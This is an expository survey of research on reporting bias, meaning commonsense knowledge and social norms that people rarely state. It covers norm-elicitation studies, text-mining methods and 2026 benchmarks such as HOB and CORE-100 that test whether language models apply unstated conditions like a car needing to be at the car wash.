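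Malle and colleagues explain the difference by the purpose of each kind of norm. People who enter a library need to know what to do there, so seeing the place brings their duties to mind. Thinking of everything they mustn't do as well would be wasteful, since most of it would never occur to anyone. For example, some beaches permit nudity, so others need a rule against it, but no beach needs a rule against murder because none allows it. On this account, the prohibitions that people list are mainly those that somebody might be tempted to break. The data fit this explanation, although Malle and colleagues did not check whether people break the listed prohibitions more often than the unlisted ones.

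People are much more likely to accept a norm than to name it, even for ordinary conduct. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017), people listed what one is allowed to do in a library. Reading appeared in 84 percent of the lists and studying in 68 percent, but being quiet appeared in only 32 percent, usually late in the list. Other people who saw the seven most common answers, including being quiet, accepted them 99 percent of the time.

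The 32 percent figure is uncertain. Each group had about 17 people, so it represents only five or six of them. Being quiet is also an odd answer to a question about what is allowed, since libraries require it. But the same gap appears for sitting and using the computers, which do fit the question. As with events, people seem to mention a norm only some of the time, and the rate can be low even when they are asked for norms directly.

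This near-unanimity counts against the strong form of Garfinkel's claim, because people measurably agree on many short statements about what behavior is proper in which places. His objection still applies to what the statements mean. Sarathy and colleagues open with the example of a man whose phone rings in a library. He whispers "hold on" and goes outside to take the call. A list of norms that includes "be quiet" doesn't show that the whisper is acceptable but taking the call inside is not.

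The prompt strongly affects which norms people name. In the 2021 study, a sentence before each picture assigned a role, such as farm worker, because waiters and customers in the same restaurant have different duties. Malle and colleagues expect that dangerous places would elicit more prohibitions than the eight fairly safe ones they used. When they asked what came to mind, only one of the ten most common answers for the restaurant matched one of the ten most common duties. A description of "everything about restaurants" is therefore a poor substitute for asking about obligations.

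### Moving actions between places

People listing the rules of a pharmacy are unlikely to write "don't drink the cough syrup", but anyone who saw the rule would accept it. The second half of these experiments points to a mechanical way to find such rules, which is to take actions that are normal in one place and ask people whether they are permitted in another. For the library, the borrowed actions were eating, walking, listening, filling boxes, washing hands, running and talking, and people accepted them as permitted only 43 percent of the time.

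Moving actions between places and roles would produce both of the pharmacy's hard cases, because drinking medicine is normal at home and walking behind the counter is normal for a pharmacist. Malle and colleagues chose their scenes from a set of 40 everyday places. Asking about seven actions from each place in each of the other 39 would take 10,920 questions (280 × 39). At a second and a half each, one person could answer them all in under five hours.

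This would work less well than the arithmetic suggests. People accepted 68 percent of the prohibitions borrowed from other scenes, so they might call many odd but harmless actions forbidden. A "no" can also mean that an action is pointless in a scene rather than wrong. Malle and colleagues left out combinations that seemed too implausible, such as checking out books in a public bathroom. That is sensible in a study of memory, but it removes some of the questions that would test the method on prohibitions nobody breaks. Acts that are normal nowhere, such as murder, would never come up, though a general rule covers most of them.

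Sarathy and colleagues also have a way to record norms that nobody has mentioned. They give each norm two numbers between 0 and 1. The lower one is the weight of evidence that the norm holds, and the upper one is 1 minus the weight of evidence that it doesn't. In a simple version, if six of ten people say that talking is forbidden in the library, one says it isn't and three don't answer, the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.9. A norm on which people are evenly split gets 0.5 and 0.5, while one that nobody has been asked about gets 0 and 1. This treats silence as ignorance instead of permission, which improves on counting mentions, but researchers still have to think of a norm before they can ask people about it.

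### The rule behind an incident

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, started from incidents instead of places. They gave crowd workers a one-sentence situation and asked for one to five rules of thumb it brought to mind, written as if explaining good and bad behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to combine an action with a judgment of it. For a situation where someone punches a friend who stole from them, the rules include that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that people should not steal. Workers wrote 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations.

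Asking people about specific incidents can get them to state norms they would otherwise have no reason to mention. For the incident "Not tipping my cashier last Tuesday", the instructions to workers give "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores" as an example of a good answer. Almost nobody would write this down unprompted, yet without such a rule it is unclear whether an act that people don't mention is required, optional or forbidden. Workers also labelled the action in each rule by legality and by how much cultural pressure they felt about it. The guidelines use wearing clothes in public as an example of strong pressure in favour, and reading before bed as an example of something left to the individual.

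The situations determine which rules people state, and 71 percent of the situations come from places where people bring their quarrels and regrets. About 62,000 are titles of posts in two Reddit communities, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Another 12,000 are headlines from the Dear Abby advice column. The collection therefore probably covers weddings, former partners and roommates far better than it covers queuing. The other 30,000 situations are sentences from short everyday stories, but Forbes and colleagues selected sentences likely to involve two people, which leaves out routines that people carry out alone.

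The instructions narrowed the range further. Forbes and colleagues wanted rules inspired by the situation, so they rejected "It's rude to point at people you don't know" when the situation was someone wanting to uninvite a friend from a wedding. Workers could also skip a situation that was too simple. Both choices keep the data relevant, but they make workers less likely to state any norm for an uneventful errand.

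Workers were also told not to add a rule that merely reversed one they had already written. This may be one reason why *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) found that many of the situations from the Reddit community about bad behaviour had few rules, and that most of those had rules supporting only one side. The researchers created rules for the other side by replacing the judgment words with their opposites.

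Researchers still use the collection. *Follow the Norm* (2026) reverses the procedure. It gives a language model a situation and its rule and asks for a short Reddit post that illustrates the rule. It also instructs the model not to mention social norms, so the posts leave the norm unstated, as real posts usually do.

When nobody breaks a prohibition, nobody confesses to breaking it or writes to an advice column about it, so the sources contain no situation that would prompt workers to state it. This is a limit of the sources, not of what the workers know. Given an invented situation such as "drinking cough syrup in the pharmacy before paying", they would probably write the rule immediately, along with one about using things that belong to someone else. Researchers could invent such situations by moving actions between places. The resulting rules would also be less likely to be short phrases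 like "be quiet", because the instructions ask for rules that make sense on their own.

What counts as obvious depends on whom researchers ask. Forbes and colleagues confined their study to English-speaking North America and point out that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal only in some cultures. Of their 137 workers, 89 percent identified as white and 94 percent had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Workers also guessed what share of people would agree with each rule. The label "universally true" meant more than 90 percent, so it reflects one person's estimate of what others think. To see how much these guesses vary, Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) later used the same rules to examine whose views language models reflect. Women and people in cities expected slightly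 more agreement with the judgments than men and people in rural areas did. Workers' guesses may also lean towards their own views, as students' guesses about who could recognise a general leaned towards their own knowledge.

### What moderators remove

People enforce many norms that they never state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as typically visible in regular behaviour that social sanctions keep in place. A record of sanctions could therefore reveal norms without anyone having to state them.

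Reddit's volunteer moderators delete comments they consider out of line, and the deleted comments form a large, rough record of broken norms. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large communities had removed over ten months. They distinguished norms shared across most of Reddit, norms shared by certain groups of communities, and norms specific to a single community.

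Removed comments supply the negative examples that ordinary accounts lack. Comparing communities helps separate general rules from local ones, since moderators in one community may delete a comment that moderators in another would leave alone. But researchers have to infer the rule from the comments, as Garfinkel had to infer a norm from an angry reply. Some removals enforce posted rules, so they are not evidence of an unwritten norm. A forbidden comment that no moderator noticed also looks the same as a permitted one.

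Removals, like complaints, provide no evidence of a norm that nobody breaks, however strictly moderators would enforce it. This matters less on Reddit than it would in a shop, because people writing under invented names break many norms they would keep face to face. A pharmacist who recorded every time she corrected a customer would soon have good evidence about where people should queue, but even after thirty years she might have none about the cough syrup.

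## Can the unstated be inferred from what people do say?

Researchers who ask people about norms have to think of the right question first. They can instead search what people have already written for things they took for granted. For example, someone who complains that both her legs hurt assumes, without saying so, that people have two legs.

### Clues in single sentences

Gordon and Van Durme suggested that programs look for such clues instead of direct statements of common knowledge. The table gives their main examples.

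| Kind of clue | Sentence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "Both my legs hurt." | People normally have two legs |
| Disconfirmed expectation | "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." | A dropped glass often breaks |
| Temporal surprise | "I hadn't slept in days." | People normally sleep at least daily |
| Implicit denial | "The tree had no branches." | Trees usually have branches |

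A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted without asserting it. The speaker with sore legs asserts that they hurt and takes for granted that she has two. Even "it isn't true that both my legs hurt" implies two legs. But one such sentence doesn't establish anything about people in general. "Both my dogs are ill" implies just as firmly that the speaker has two dogs, and most people don't. Presuppositions can also reveal background conditions. For example, "I forgot the money to buy groceries" shows that people use money to buy things.

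In the sentence about the glass, "but" signals that the outcome goes against what a listener would expect, so removing the "not" gives the normal outcome. A gap in sleep is worth mentioning only if it is unusually long, which is why people don't say they haven't slept in two hours. People also have little reason to mention that a tree lacks branches unless trees usually have them. Some implied denials are vague, though. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that pencils aren't always blue, but not that they are usually yellow.

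Without such expectations, a program can miss what is unusual. Gordon recalls that the quiz-playing system Watson, given a clue asking for the anatomical oddity of the gymnast George Eyser, answered "What is a leg?" The oddity was that Eyser was missing a leg.

### Testing the inferred rules

*Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences* (Gordon and Schubert, 2011) describes a program that finds sentences using eight handwritten search patterns, built around cues such as "but didn't" and "hoping to". The program strips the details from each sentence and turns it into an if-then rule. For example, one sentence describes a ship that weighed anchor and ran out its big guns but did not fire. The program reversed "did not fire" and produced the rule that if a ship weighs anchor and runs out its big guns, it may fire a shot.

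"But" can also contrast something good with something bad, as in "He is very clever but eccentric." Reversing this sentence would produce the rule that clever men may not be eccentric. The program therefore looks up both words in a dictionary of positive and negative terms, and leaves the ending unchanged if one is positive and the other negative.

Two judges rated 100 rules drawn from personal stories on blogs, on a scale from 1 (a reasonable general claim) to 5 (a bad one). Their average ratings were 1.84 and 2.45, with a correlation of 0.55. Both gave a 1 to the rule that a person who texts a man may get a reply. A typical bad rule was that a girl who sits down in a common room may hope to avoid pointless conversations, which was true only of the girl in that story.

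These ratings are encouraging, but nearly every rule contains the word "may", which makes it easy to accept. The rules also reflect speakers' expectations, which may be prejudices. From "She was poor but proud", the program derived that a poor woman may not be proud. Such rules are hard to filter out by counting repetitions, because the same pair of clauses rarely appears twice.

Gordon and Schubert, in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, used temporal surprise to estimate how often people do things. Direct statements of frequency often describe extraordinary events, such as almost daily clashes between students and security forces, so the program combined them with two other kinds of evidence. "He hasn't slept in two days" suggests that people sleep at least about every two days, and "I went to the dentist last year" suggests that people go at most about once a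 year.

For complaints about gaps, the program starts with the shortest interval and moves to the next longer one if the longer one has at least two thirds as many mentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people complain of not having slept for hours, 90 for days and 50 for weeks. The program moves from hours to days and stops there, because 50 is less than two thirds of 90. The resulting estimate, that people sleep daily or several times a week, isn't distorted by people who exaggerate.

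Two judges rated 200 of the resulting claims at 2.45 and 2.46 on the same kind of scale. When the researchers labelled events "daily" instead, the ratings were worse, at 3.06 and 3.51. This comparison somewhat favors the program, because the "daily" labels also covered events that the program had set aside as not happening regularly. Gordon and Schubert judged 100 of the events set aside and thought that about 30 of them were regular. The program had set an event aside when it found too few phrases about its timing, so reporting bias affected this method too.

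### Learning from what writers omit

A program can use the omissions themselves as evidence instead of searching for revealing sentences. *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues, 2011) applies this idea to news stories. A reporter who writes that Denver beat the visiting team, Kansas City, doesn't add that Kansas City lost or that Denver was playing at home, because readers can infer both. But a reporter who describes a man as "an Egyptian-born Canadian" mentions his citizenship because readers would otherwise assume that he was Egyptian.

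Sorower and colleagues turned these habits into rules that separate what is true from what a text mentions. For birthplace and citizenship, the rules are roughly as follows.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| What the text mentions is true | if the story gives a birthplace, it is correct |
| The text mentions what is true | if someone is Canadian, the story includes it |
| People share certain expectations | someone born in Egypt is an Egyptian citizen |
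| Writers omit what readers will correctly infer | if the story gives Egypt as the birthplace of an Egyptian, it omits his citizenship |
| Writers mention what readers would otherwise get wrong | if the story gives Egypt as the birthplace of a Canadian, it includes his citizenship |

Some of these rules conflict, and reporters don't mention everything that is true. Each rule therefore has a weight, *w*, and the probability of a possible state of affairs is proportional to exp(Σ *w*), where the sum covers every rule that the state satisfies. Breaking a rule with a large weight makes a state unlikely but not impossible.

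The program learns the shared expectations and the weights in four steps:

1. It proposes expectations by looking for facts that tend to appear together in the articles.
2. Using the current weights, it estimates the facts that the articles leave out.
3. It adjusts the weights to fit the articles with those facts filled in.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the weights settle, which takes only a few rounds.

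Of the 41 stories about ships hijacked by Somali pirates, 16 gave both the country of the ship's owner and the country whose flag it flew, and the two countries differed in 14 of them. A learner that used only these 16 stories would conclude that the countries match in 2 of 16 cases, or 12.5 percent. The other 25 stories gave just one country. If reporters omitted the second because it was the same, the countries match in 27 of the 41 stories, or 66 percent.

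Sorower and colleagues compared their program with one that assumed writers omit facts at random.

| Test | Omissions follow Grice | Omissions are random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recoverable football results reconstructed | 100% | 50% |
| Probability given to the expected citizenship | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| Probability given to the expected birthplace | 1.000 | 0.565 |
| Probability given to the expected owner's country | 1.000 | 0.459 |
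| Probability given to the expected flag country | 1.000 | 0.519 |

The football result is the most convincing, because if one team lost, the other must have won. It comes from only 55 test games, but the omissions were clearly not random. Writers mentioned either the winner or the loser, but not both, in 98 percent of the games. If they had decided independently whether to mention each, with the same probability for both, they would have done so in at most half.

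Sorower and colleagues report no outside check on the missing facts, so the other perfect scores show little more than that the program applied its assumption consistently. Many owners register their ships abroad, so a reporter who gave only the flag may not have known who owned the ship. The citizenship articles don't fit the assumption well either. Six gave both a birthplace and a citizenship, and in four of those the two countries were the same, so the writer could have left one out.

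In a further test, a program learned from artificial articles, none of which contained all four facts about a game. It still reconstructed 41 percent of the games in equally sparse articles. One of the rules it had learned was that the home team always wins.

Scripts require reasoning about time, which this program can't do. Sorower and colleagues point out that a story about the release of a hijacked ship needn't mention its capture, because the later event implies the earlier one. Getting off a plane similarly implies having unfastened a seat belt. They leave such cases to future work, and warn that the computation grows exponentially with the number of related facts. Their hijacking domain has more than ten types of fact, and the InScript template for a flight has 29 types of event.

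### What verbs imply

People rarely write that their house is bigger than they are, but they often write that they entered it, which implies that it is. Forbes and Choi (2017), in *Verb Physics*, used such verbs to infer the relative size, weight, strength, rigidity and speed of things. For example, "x threw y" usually implies that x is larger and heavier than y, and that y is moving faster.

Inference is difficult because a program initially has no information about what throwing implies or how people compare with basketballs. Forbes and Choi's program estimates both together. If people often write about someone throwing a basketball, it links its estimate for the verb to its estimate for the pair of objects. Evidence that people are larger than basketballs then raises the probability that throwers are larger than what they throw, which in turn raises the probability that people are larger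 than stones. Other links connect similar verbs, similar objects and related properties such as size and weight.

Forbes and Choi had crowd workers judge 813 verb patterns and 3,656 pairs of objects, and kept the comparisons on which at least two of three workers agreed. Their program used a small share of these judgments to predict others.

| Method | Accuracy on verb patterns | Accuracy on pairs of objects |
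|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Classifier using word similarity | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Program, with 5% of the judgments of the other kind | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Program, with 20% of the judgments of the other kind | 0.75 | 0.70 |

"The other kind" means judgments about objects when the program is predicting verbs, and about verbs when it is predicting objects. With only 5 percent of these, the program did no better than the classifier. The gain therefore depended on people directly stating a fair amount of the obvious, which the text helped extend to new cases.

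Some errors came from verbs with several meanings. A person who catches a ball is slower than the ball, but a person who catches a runner is faster than the runner. Other errors came from figurative language, since a government can contain a revolution without being physically larger than it. The method also applies only to properties that affect what people can do with things, so a description of someone entering a house implies something about the house's size but not its colour.

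### Children's books and people's questions

Some writers state the obvious more often than others because they have different readers or purposes. Books for small children contain more simple facts than ordinary web text. To test whether this helps a program, Romero and Razniewski gave the early language model BERT further training on such books and asked it to fill in blanks in simple sentences. On a set of basic properties, its first answer was correct 10.6 percent of the time, up from 9.1 percent before the training. The share of correct answers rose from 32.7 to 37.4 percent on a second set, of everyday statements, but fell slightly on a third.

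These are modest gains, though the books amount to only two megabytes of text. The books also have a bias of their own. When prompted for what bears do, the retrained model output eating and sleeping, but also singing and dancing. The test covered properties of things, not the steps of activities.

Questions are a less obvious source of facts that people rarely state. Someone who asks "Why do dogs bark?" assumes that dogs bark, and has to mention it to ask for the reason. Romero, Razniewski and colleagues (2019), in *Commonsense Properties from Query Logs and Question Answering Forums*, built a collection called Quasimodo from such questions. They typed openings like "why do cats" into search engines, added one letter after another, and recorded the suggested endings. They also searched question-and-answer sites. A program then rewrote each question as a statement, so that "why are chimpanzees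 endangered" became "chimpanzees are endangered".

People also ask about strange things, and the popular searches that engines suggest are often sensational. Romero and colleagues therefore checked the statements against sources such as Wikipedia, books and image tags, and ranked them. The resulting collection has about 2.3 million statements about 80,000 subjects. For a sample of common animals and occupations, crowd workers rated its highest-ranked statements nearly as good as those in ConceptNet, a collection written largely by volunteers. It also had more than ten times as many statements on these subjects as ConceptNet did.

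### Events that merely occur together

To build a script, a learner also has to work out which events belong together. Most script learners infer this from how often events appear together in text, but *Causal Inference of Script Knowledge* gives an example where this fails. People who watch a sad film may eat popcorn and may cry, so stories that mention popcorn will often mention crying, although eating popcorn does not cause crying.

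Suppose that 50 of 100 people watch a sad film, and 40 of those 50 eat popcorn. Half of the viewers with popcorn cry, and so do half of those without. Of the 50 people who don't watch the film, five eat popcorn and none cry. Overall, 20 of the 45 popcorn eaters cry (44 percent), compared with 5 of the 55 others (9 percent), but only because popcorn eaters are more likely to have watched the film.

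The paper therefore asks how likely an event would be if someone inserted another event into the story and left everything before it unchanged:

*p*(next event | do(inserted event)) = average over contexts of *p*(next event | inserted event, context)

In the example, inserting popcorn leaves the probability of crying at 25 percent. This works only if the context includes the film, which a writer may have left out, so the researchers had annotators add likely unstated events to their examples, which came from novels.

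Judges rated from 0 to 100 how likely one event was to follow from another. This method averaged 49.7, compared with 36.0 for a model of event sequences and 34.9 for a standard measure of association. When the programs had to continue a chain of three events, the method scored 60.1 and the sequence model 57.4, a difference too small to be reliable.

The method removes false links more than it restores missing steps. Annotators chose from six candidate events taken from existing collections and news text, so the results could not include a step missing from all of those sources. The calculation also concerns events as texts present them, so it does not correct for how often texts mention them.

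### A bath, a flight and a pharmacy

None of these studies measured how many steps of a routine they could recover. The invented sentences below use the norm of standing back from the customer at a pharmacy counter to suggest what each kind of evidence might contribute.

| Evidence | Bath | Flight | Standing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "I couldn't find the plug." | "I couldn't get my seat belt undone." | "I had to remind him to stand back." |
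| Disconfirmed expectation | "I ran the hot tap, but the water stayed cold." | "We landed, but nobody stood up." | "He saw I was talking, but he didn't step back." |
| Temporal surprise | "I haven't had a bath in weeks." | "We haven't had a drink in six hours." | none |
| Verbs | "I climbed into the bath." | "I put my bag in the locker." | none |
| Questions | "Why do baths make people sleepy?" | "Why can't passengers stand up during landing?" | "Why do pharmacies have a line on the floor?" |
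| Children's books | "Out comes the plug!" | "Click goes the belt." | "We wait behind the line." |

The stuck seat belt is the most promising case. None of the InScript flight stories mentioned unfastening a belt, but a passenger whose belt jams has a reason to mention it, and a single complaint can show that passengers normally undo their belts. The program that learns from omissions would help less here because it proposes rules only about facts that some article mentions, so at least a few writers would need to mention the belt coming off.

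Norms are harder to infer, because "but" can mark either an unusual outcome or bad behaviour. Gordon and Schubert's patterns would turn the complaint about the man at the counter into a rule that a man who sees someone talking may step back, which leaves out that he ought to. A question such as "Why can't passengers stand up during landing?" is better evidence of a norm, since "can't" marks a prohibition and people often ask about rules that seem pointless. But Quasimodo also groups being quiet in class with talking, sleeping and misbehaving, because people ask about all of them, so a learner can't tell from that group what students are supposed to do.

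Except for some presuppositions, all the single-sentence clues appear only when something goes against expectations. Belts jam and people stand too close, but nobody is surprised that a customer didn't drink the cough syrup before paying, or wonders why customers don't. Gordon and Van Durme concluded that, at worst, reporting bias may limit how much a program can learn from text.

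## Do language models fill the gap?

Gordon and Van Durme wrote about programs that collect claims from text one at a time. A language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, so it might generalise from what people write to what they leave out. Researchers have tested this since 2020. On the whole, models have more of the unstated knowledge than their behaviour suggests, and recent work has focused on whether they use it.

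### Results from before 2025

*Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that language models judged the plausibility of frequent but rarely mentioned actions better than word counts did. But the models also overestimated the plausibility of very rare events, which made the existing bias worse.

Colour was a common test case. Early language models exaggerated reporting bias about colours, but much larger ones overcame some of it. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, found that training on images as well as text helped with colours, shapes and materials but did not remove the bias.

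*Event knowledge in large language models* tested how models rate paired sentences. The models almost always rated a possible event above an impossible one, such as a teacher buying a laptop over a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent in rating a likely event above an unlikely one, such as a nanny tutoring a boy over a boy tutoring a nanny. This fits the earlier point that text is better evidence that something happens than of how often it happens.

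Sancheti and Rudinger (2021), in *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, asked models to list the steps of everyday scenarios. The lists were poor, with steps missing, repeated, irrelevant or out of order. They improved after the researchers gave a model some extra training on lists written by people and had other models correct its output. But people's lists have gaps too, so producing similar ones is a limited achievement.

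Kurch, Ryzhova and Demberg (2024) tested whether language models draw atypicality inferences. For example, many readers who are told that John paid the cashier infer that he doesn't usually pay. The models failed to draw these inferences. They had the script knowledge and could recognise the remark as redundant, but they did not treat the redundancy as a sign that the speaker meant something by it. Much of the research from 2026 reports a similar gap between having knowledge and using it.

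### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time.

A car has to be at the car wash to be washed, which is so obvious that people have no reason to mention it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model may correctly recommend driving there either because the car has to be there or because it recommends driving for most errands. To tell which, they also ask about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is the sensible answer.

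Their first experiment used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This allowed the researchers to calculate the exact probability of each answer and combine the two into a score:

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score favours walking. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near. If the need to have the car there decided a model's answer, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance.

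None of the models worked this way. Their scores for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as their scores for coffee, but were lower by a roughly constant amount. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee, or odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking, and 4.9 for the car wash, or about 130 to 1. The errand therefore shifted the score towards driving, but not enough to change the answer at that distance. The model switched to driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for coffee.

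GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that correctly recommended driving to a car wash at every distance. However, it had only a slight preference for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so the car wash errand only had to shift its preference slightly. Its score for the car wash still fell with distance, although distance should not matter. Li and colleagues had the models answer without writing out any reasoning, so the same models might do better if allowed to reason first.

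### The Heuristic Override Benchmark

Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB, to find out how widespread such errors are. Each scenario combines a tempting cue with an unstated condition. The cue may be that an option is near, quick or cheap, or that its name sounds right, as a gas station might for someone who needs a new tire. The conditions come in five kinds:

- Presence: the object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
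- Capability: the chosen means must be able to do the job, which rules out carrying a sofa on foot.
- Validity: a precondition must hold, so nobody should drive on a flat tire.
- Scope: the place has to offer the service.
- Procedure: an earlier step must be complete, or the shop must be open.

Of the 500 questions, 142 contain a hidden condition and 141 are rewrites without it. The rest vary how strong the cue is or how explicit the hint is, or contain no conflict. Fourteen models each answered every question ten times.

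Two early findings from HOB sounded alarming, but neither means quite what it seems to. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) cites both: no model scored above 75 percent, and 12 of the 14 models did worse, by up to 39 points, once the condition was removed.

The 75 percent figure depends on strict scoring, which gives credit for a question only if all ten answers are right. A model that is right 95 percent of the time on every question would score about 60 percent, because 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.6. The figure also covers all 500 questions, including those with no hidden condition. On the 142 questions that have one, models answered correctly 84 percent of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 71 to 94 percent.

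The second finding suggests that some models choose the cautious option by default, but HOB can't establish this because its rewrites change too much. For example, a question about washing a car before a road trip becomes one about collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday. Li and colleagues audited 100 of these pairs and found only four similar enough for a fair comparison. The grading was also less reliable for the rewrites. HOB uses another language model as the judge, and human graders agreed with it less often on questions without the condition.

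HOB is still useful for showing where errors occur. Models correctly answered 61.5 percent of the questions about presence, compared with 82 to 93 percent for the other four kinds. GPT-OSS-120B, which had done so well on the car wash, correctly answered only 32 percent of the presence questions. Models also did worse when the cue was stronger. In 19 scenarios that had versions with weak, medium and strong cues, accuracy was 84, 76 and 70 percent.

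### Changing one word

To make fairer comparisons, Li and colleagues wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios whose two main versions differ by a word or two. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the sensible choice, because a couch is too heavy for a person to carry and a lamp is not. Five people rated every version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the answer. In July 2026, ten models chose between two options seven times for each version.

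Li and colleagues scored the models on selectivity:

*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

Here *p*_A is how often the model chooses the cautious option when the condition applies, and *p*_R is how often it does so when the condition is absent. A model that always recommends driving would get a perfect score on ordinary car wash questions but a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0. The table's second and third columns give *p*_A and *p*_R, so the best models have a high number followed by a low one. The fourth column covers only the 16 presence scenarios.

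| Model | Correct when an unstated condition applies | Wrongly applies an absent condition | Correct on presence scenarios | Correct when the condition is stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 85% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 96% | 100% |
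| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 69% | 95% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 48% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% | 97% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | not reported | not reported |

All ten models applied a condition that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, but it chose the cautious option in 18 percent of the cases that didn't call for it. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was as selective as the human raters, and the raters' scores are inflated because the researchers kept only the scenarios on which the raters agreed.

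Results for presence scenarios vary much more. Four models were right at least 96 percent of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B were wrong more than half the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46 percent of the time on average. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem. By July 2026 this was true of some frontier models, but hardly of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. The viral question may have been in some models' training data, which would inflate these scores, and later models may behave differently.

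The obvious remedy is to tell the model to list the necessary conditions before it answers. On HOB, this raised GPT-5.4's strict score from 66 to 75 percent. On CORE-100, it barely changed the model's accuracy when a condition applied, and it made the model apply absent conditions 5 points more often. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model that the researchers had planned to test reliably improved results, by 4 points. When another prompt told models to imagine that the most important resource in the question was missing, DeepSeek R1 applied absent conditions 31 points more often.

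### Is the condition there but unused?

Li, Krishnan and Padman looked for an explanation inside two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. The study examined these numbers with two standard methods.

The first method, a linear probe, is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's internal numbers. Here the property was whether a question contained the hidden condition. The researchers trained one probe per layer and tested it on scenarios it had not seen. The best probes were right 94.5 percent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. But the probes' readings correlated only weakly with the models' answers (0.13 and 0.22).

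A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The second method, activation patching, tests whether the model uses the information. The researchers ran the model on a version of the question that stated the condition and saved the numbers at the final position in one layer. They then ran it on the version that omitted the condition, replaced the numbers at the same place with the saved ones, and measured how the answer changed.

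| | Gap in favour of the right answer, before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, condition applies | 1.40 | 7.78 |
| Qwen3-14B, condition absent | 1.66 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, condition applies | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, condition absent | 0.05 | 0.07 |

In Qwen3-14B, patching multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 590 when the condition applied. When the condition was absent, patching reduced the right answer's lead in log-probability, but the right answer stayed ahead on average. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching had almost no effect. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the models represent the condition but don't reliably use it in the decision, which they call a routing problem rather than a knowledge problem.

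The probe results are weak evidence for this. The study took its scenarios from HOB, where the two versions of a question often differ in much more than the condition. A probe may therefore detect only that one version mentions washing a car and the other buying a gift card, without the model representing that the car has to be present. CORE-100 would be a better test because its versions differ by one word. On the older questions, GPT-OSS-120B seemed to miss conditions more than it over-applied them, but on CORE-100 it did the opposite.

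The patching results are harder to explain away, because the same saved numbers had very different effects depending on whether the condition applied. But the main figure is an average, and Qwen3-14B already favoured the right answer on average before patching, so we can't tell from it how many wrong answers became right. The failure in GPT-OSS-20B is also ambiguous, since the model may use the condition at a layer or position that the researchers didn't patch. Results from two models of moderate size can show that the pattern is possible, but not that it explains the errors of larger models whose internal numbers are not public.

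A simpler way to separate having knowledge from using it is to test the knowledge directly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, did this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists and a fact that ruled one of them out. In their example, a physicist made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, which rules out Albert Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi. They also asked two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist.

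On a low thinking setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both separate questions correctly for 76 percent of the pairs, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 19 percent of those cases. On a high setting, this error rate fell to 2.6 percent. GPT-5.2 improved much less with more thinking, from 7.9 to 6.3 percent. In these cases the models had the relevant facts but failed to apply them, although the task is very different from everyday routines.

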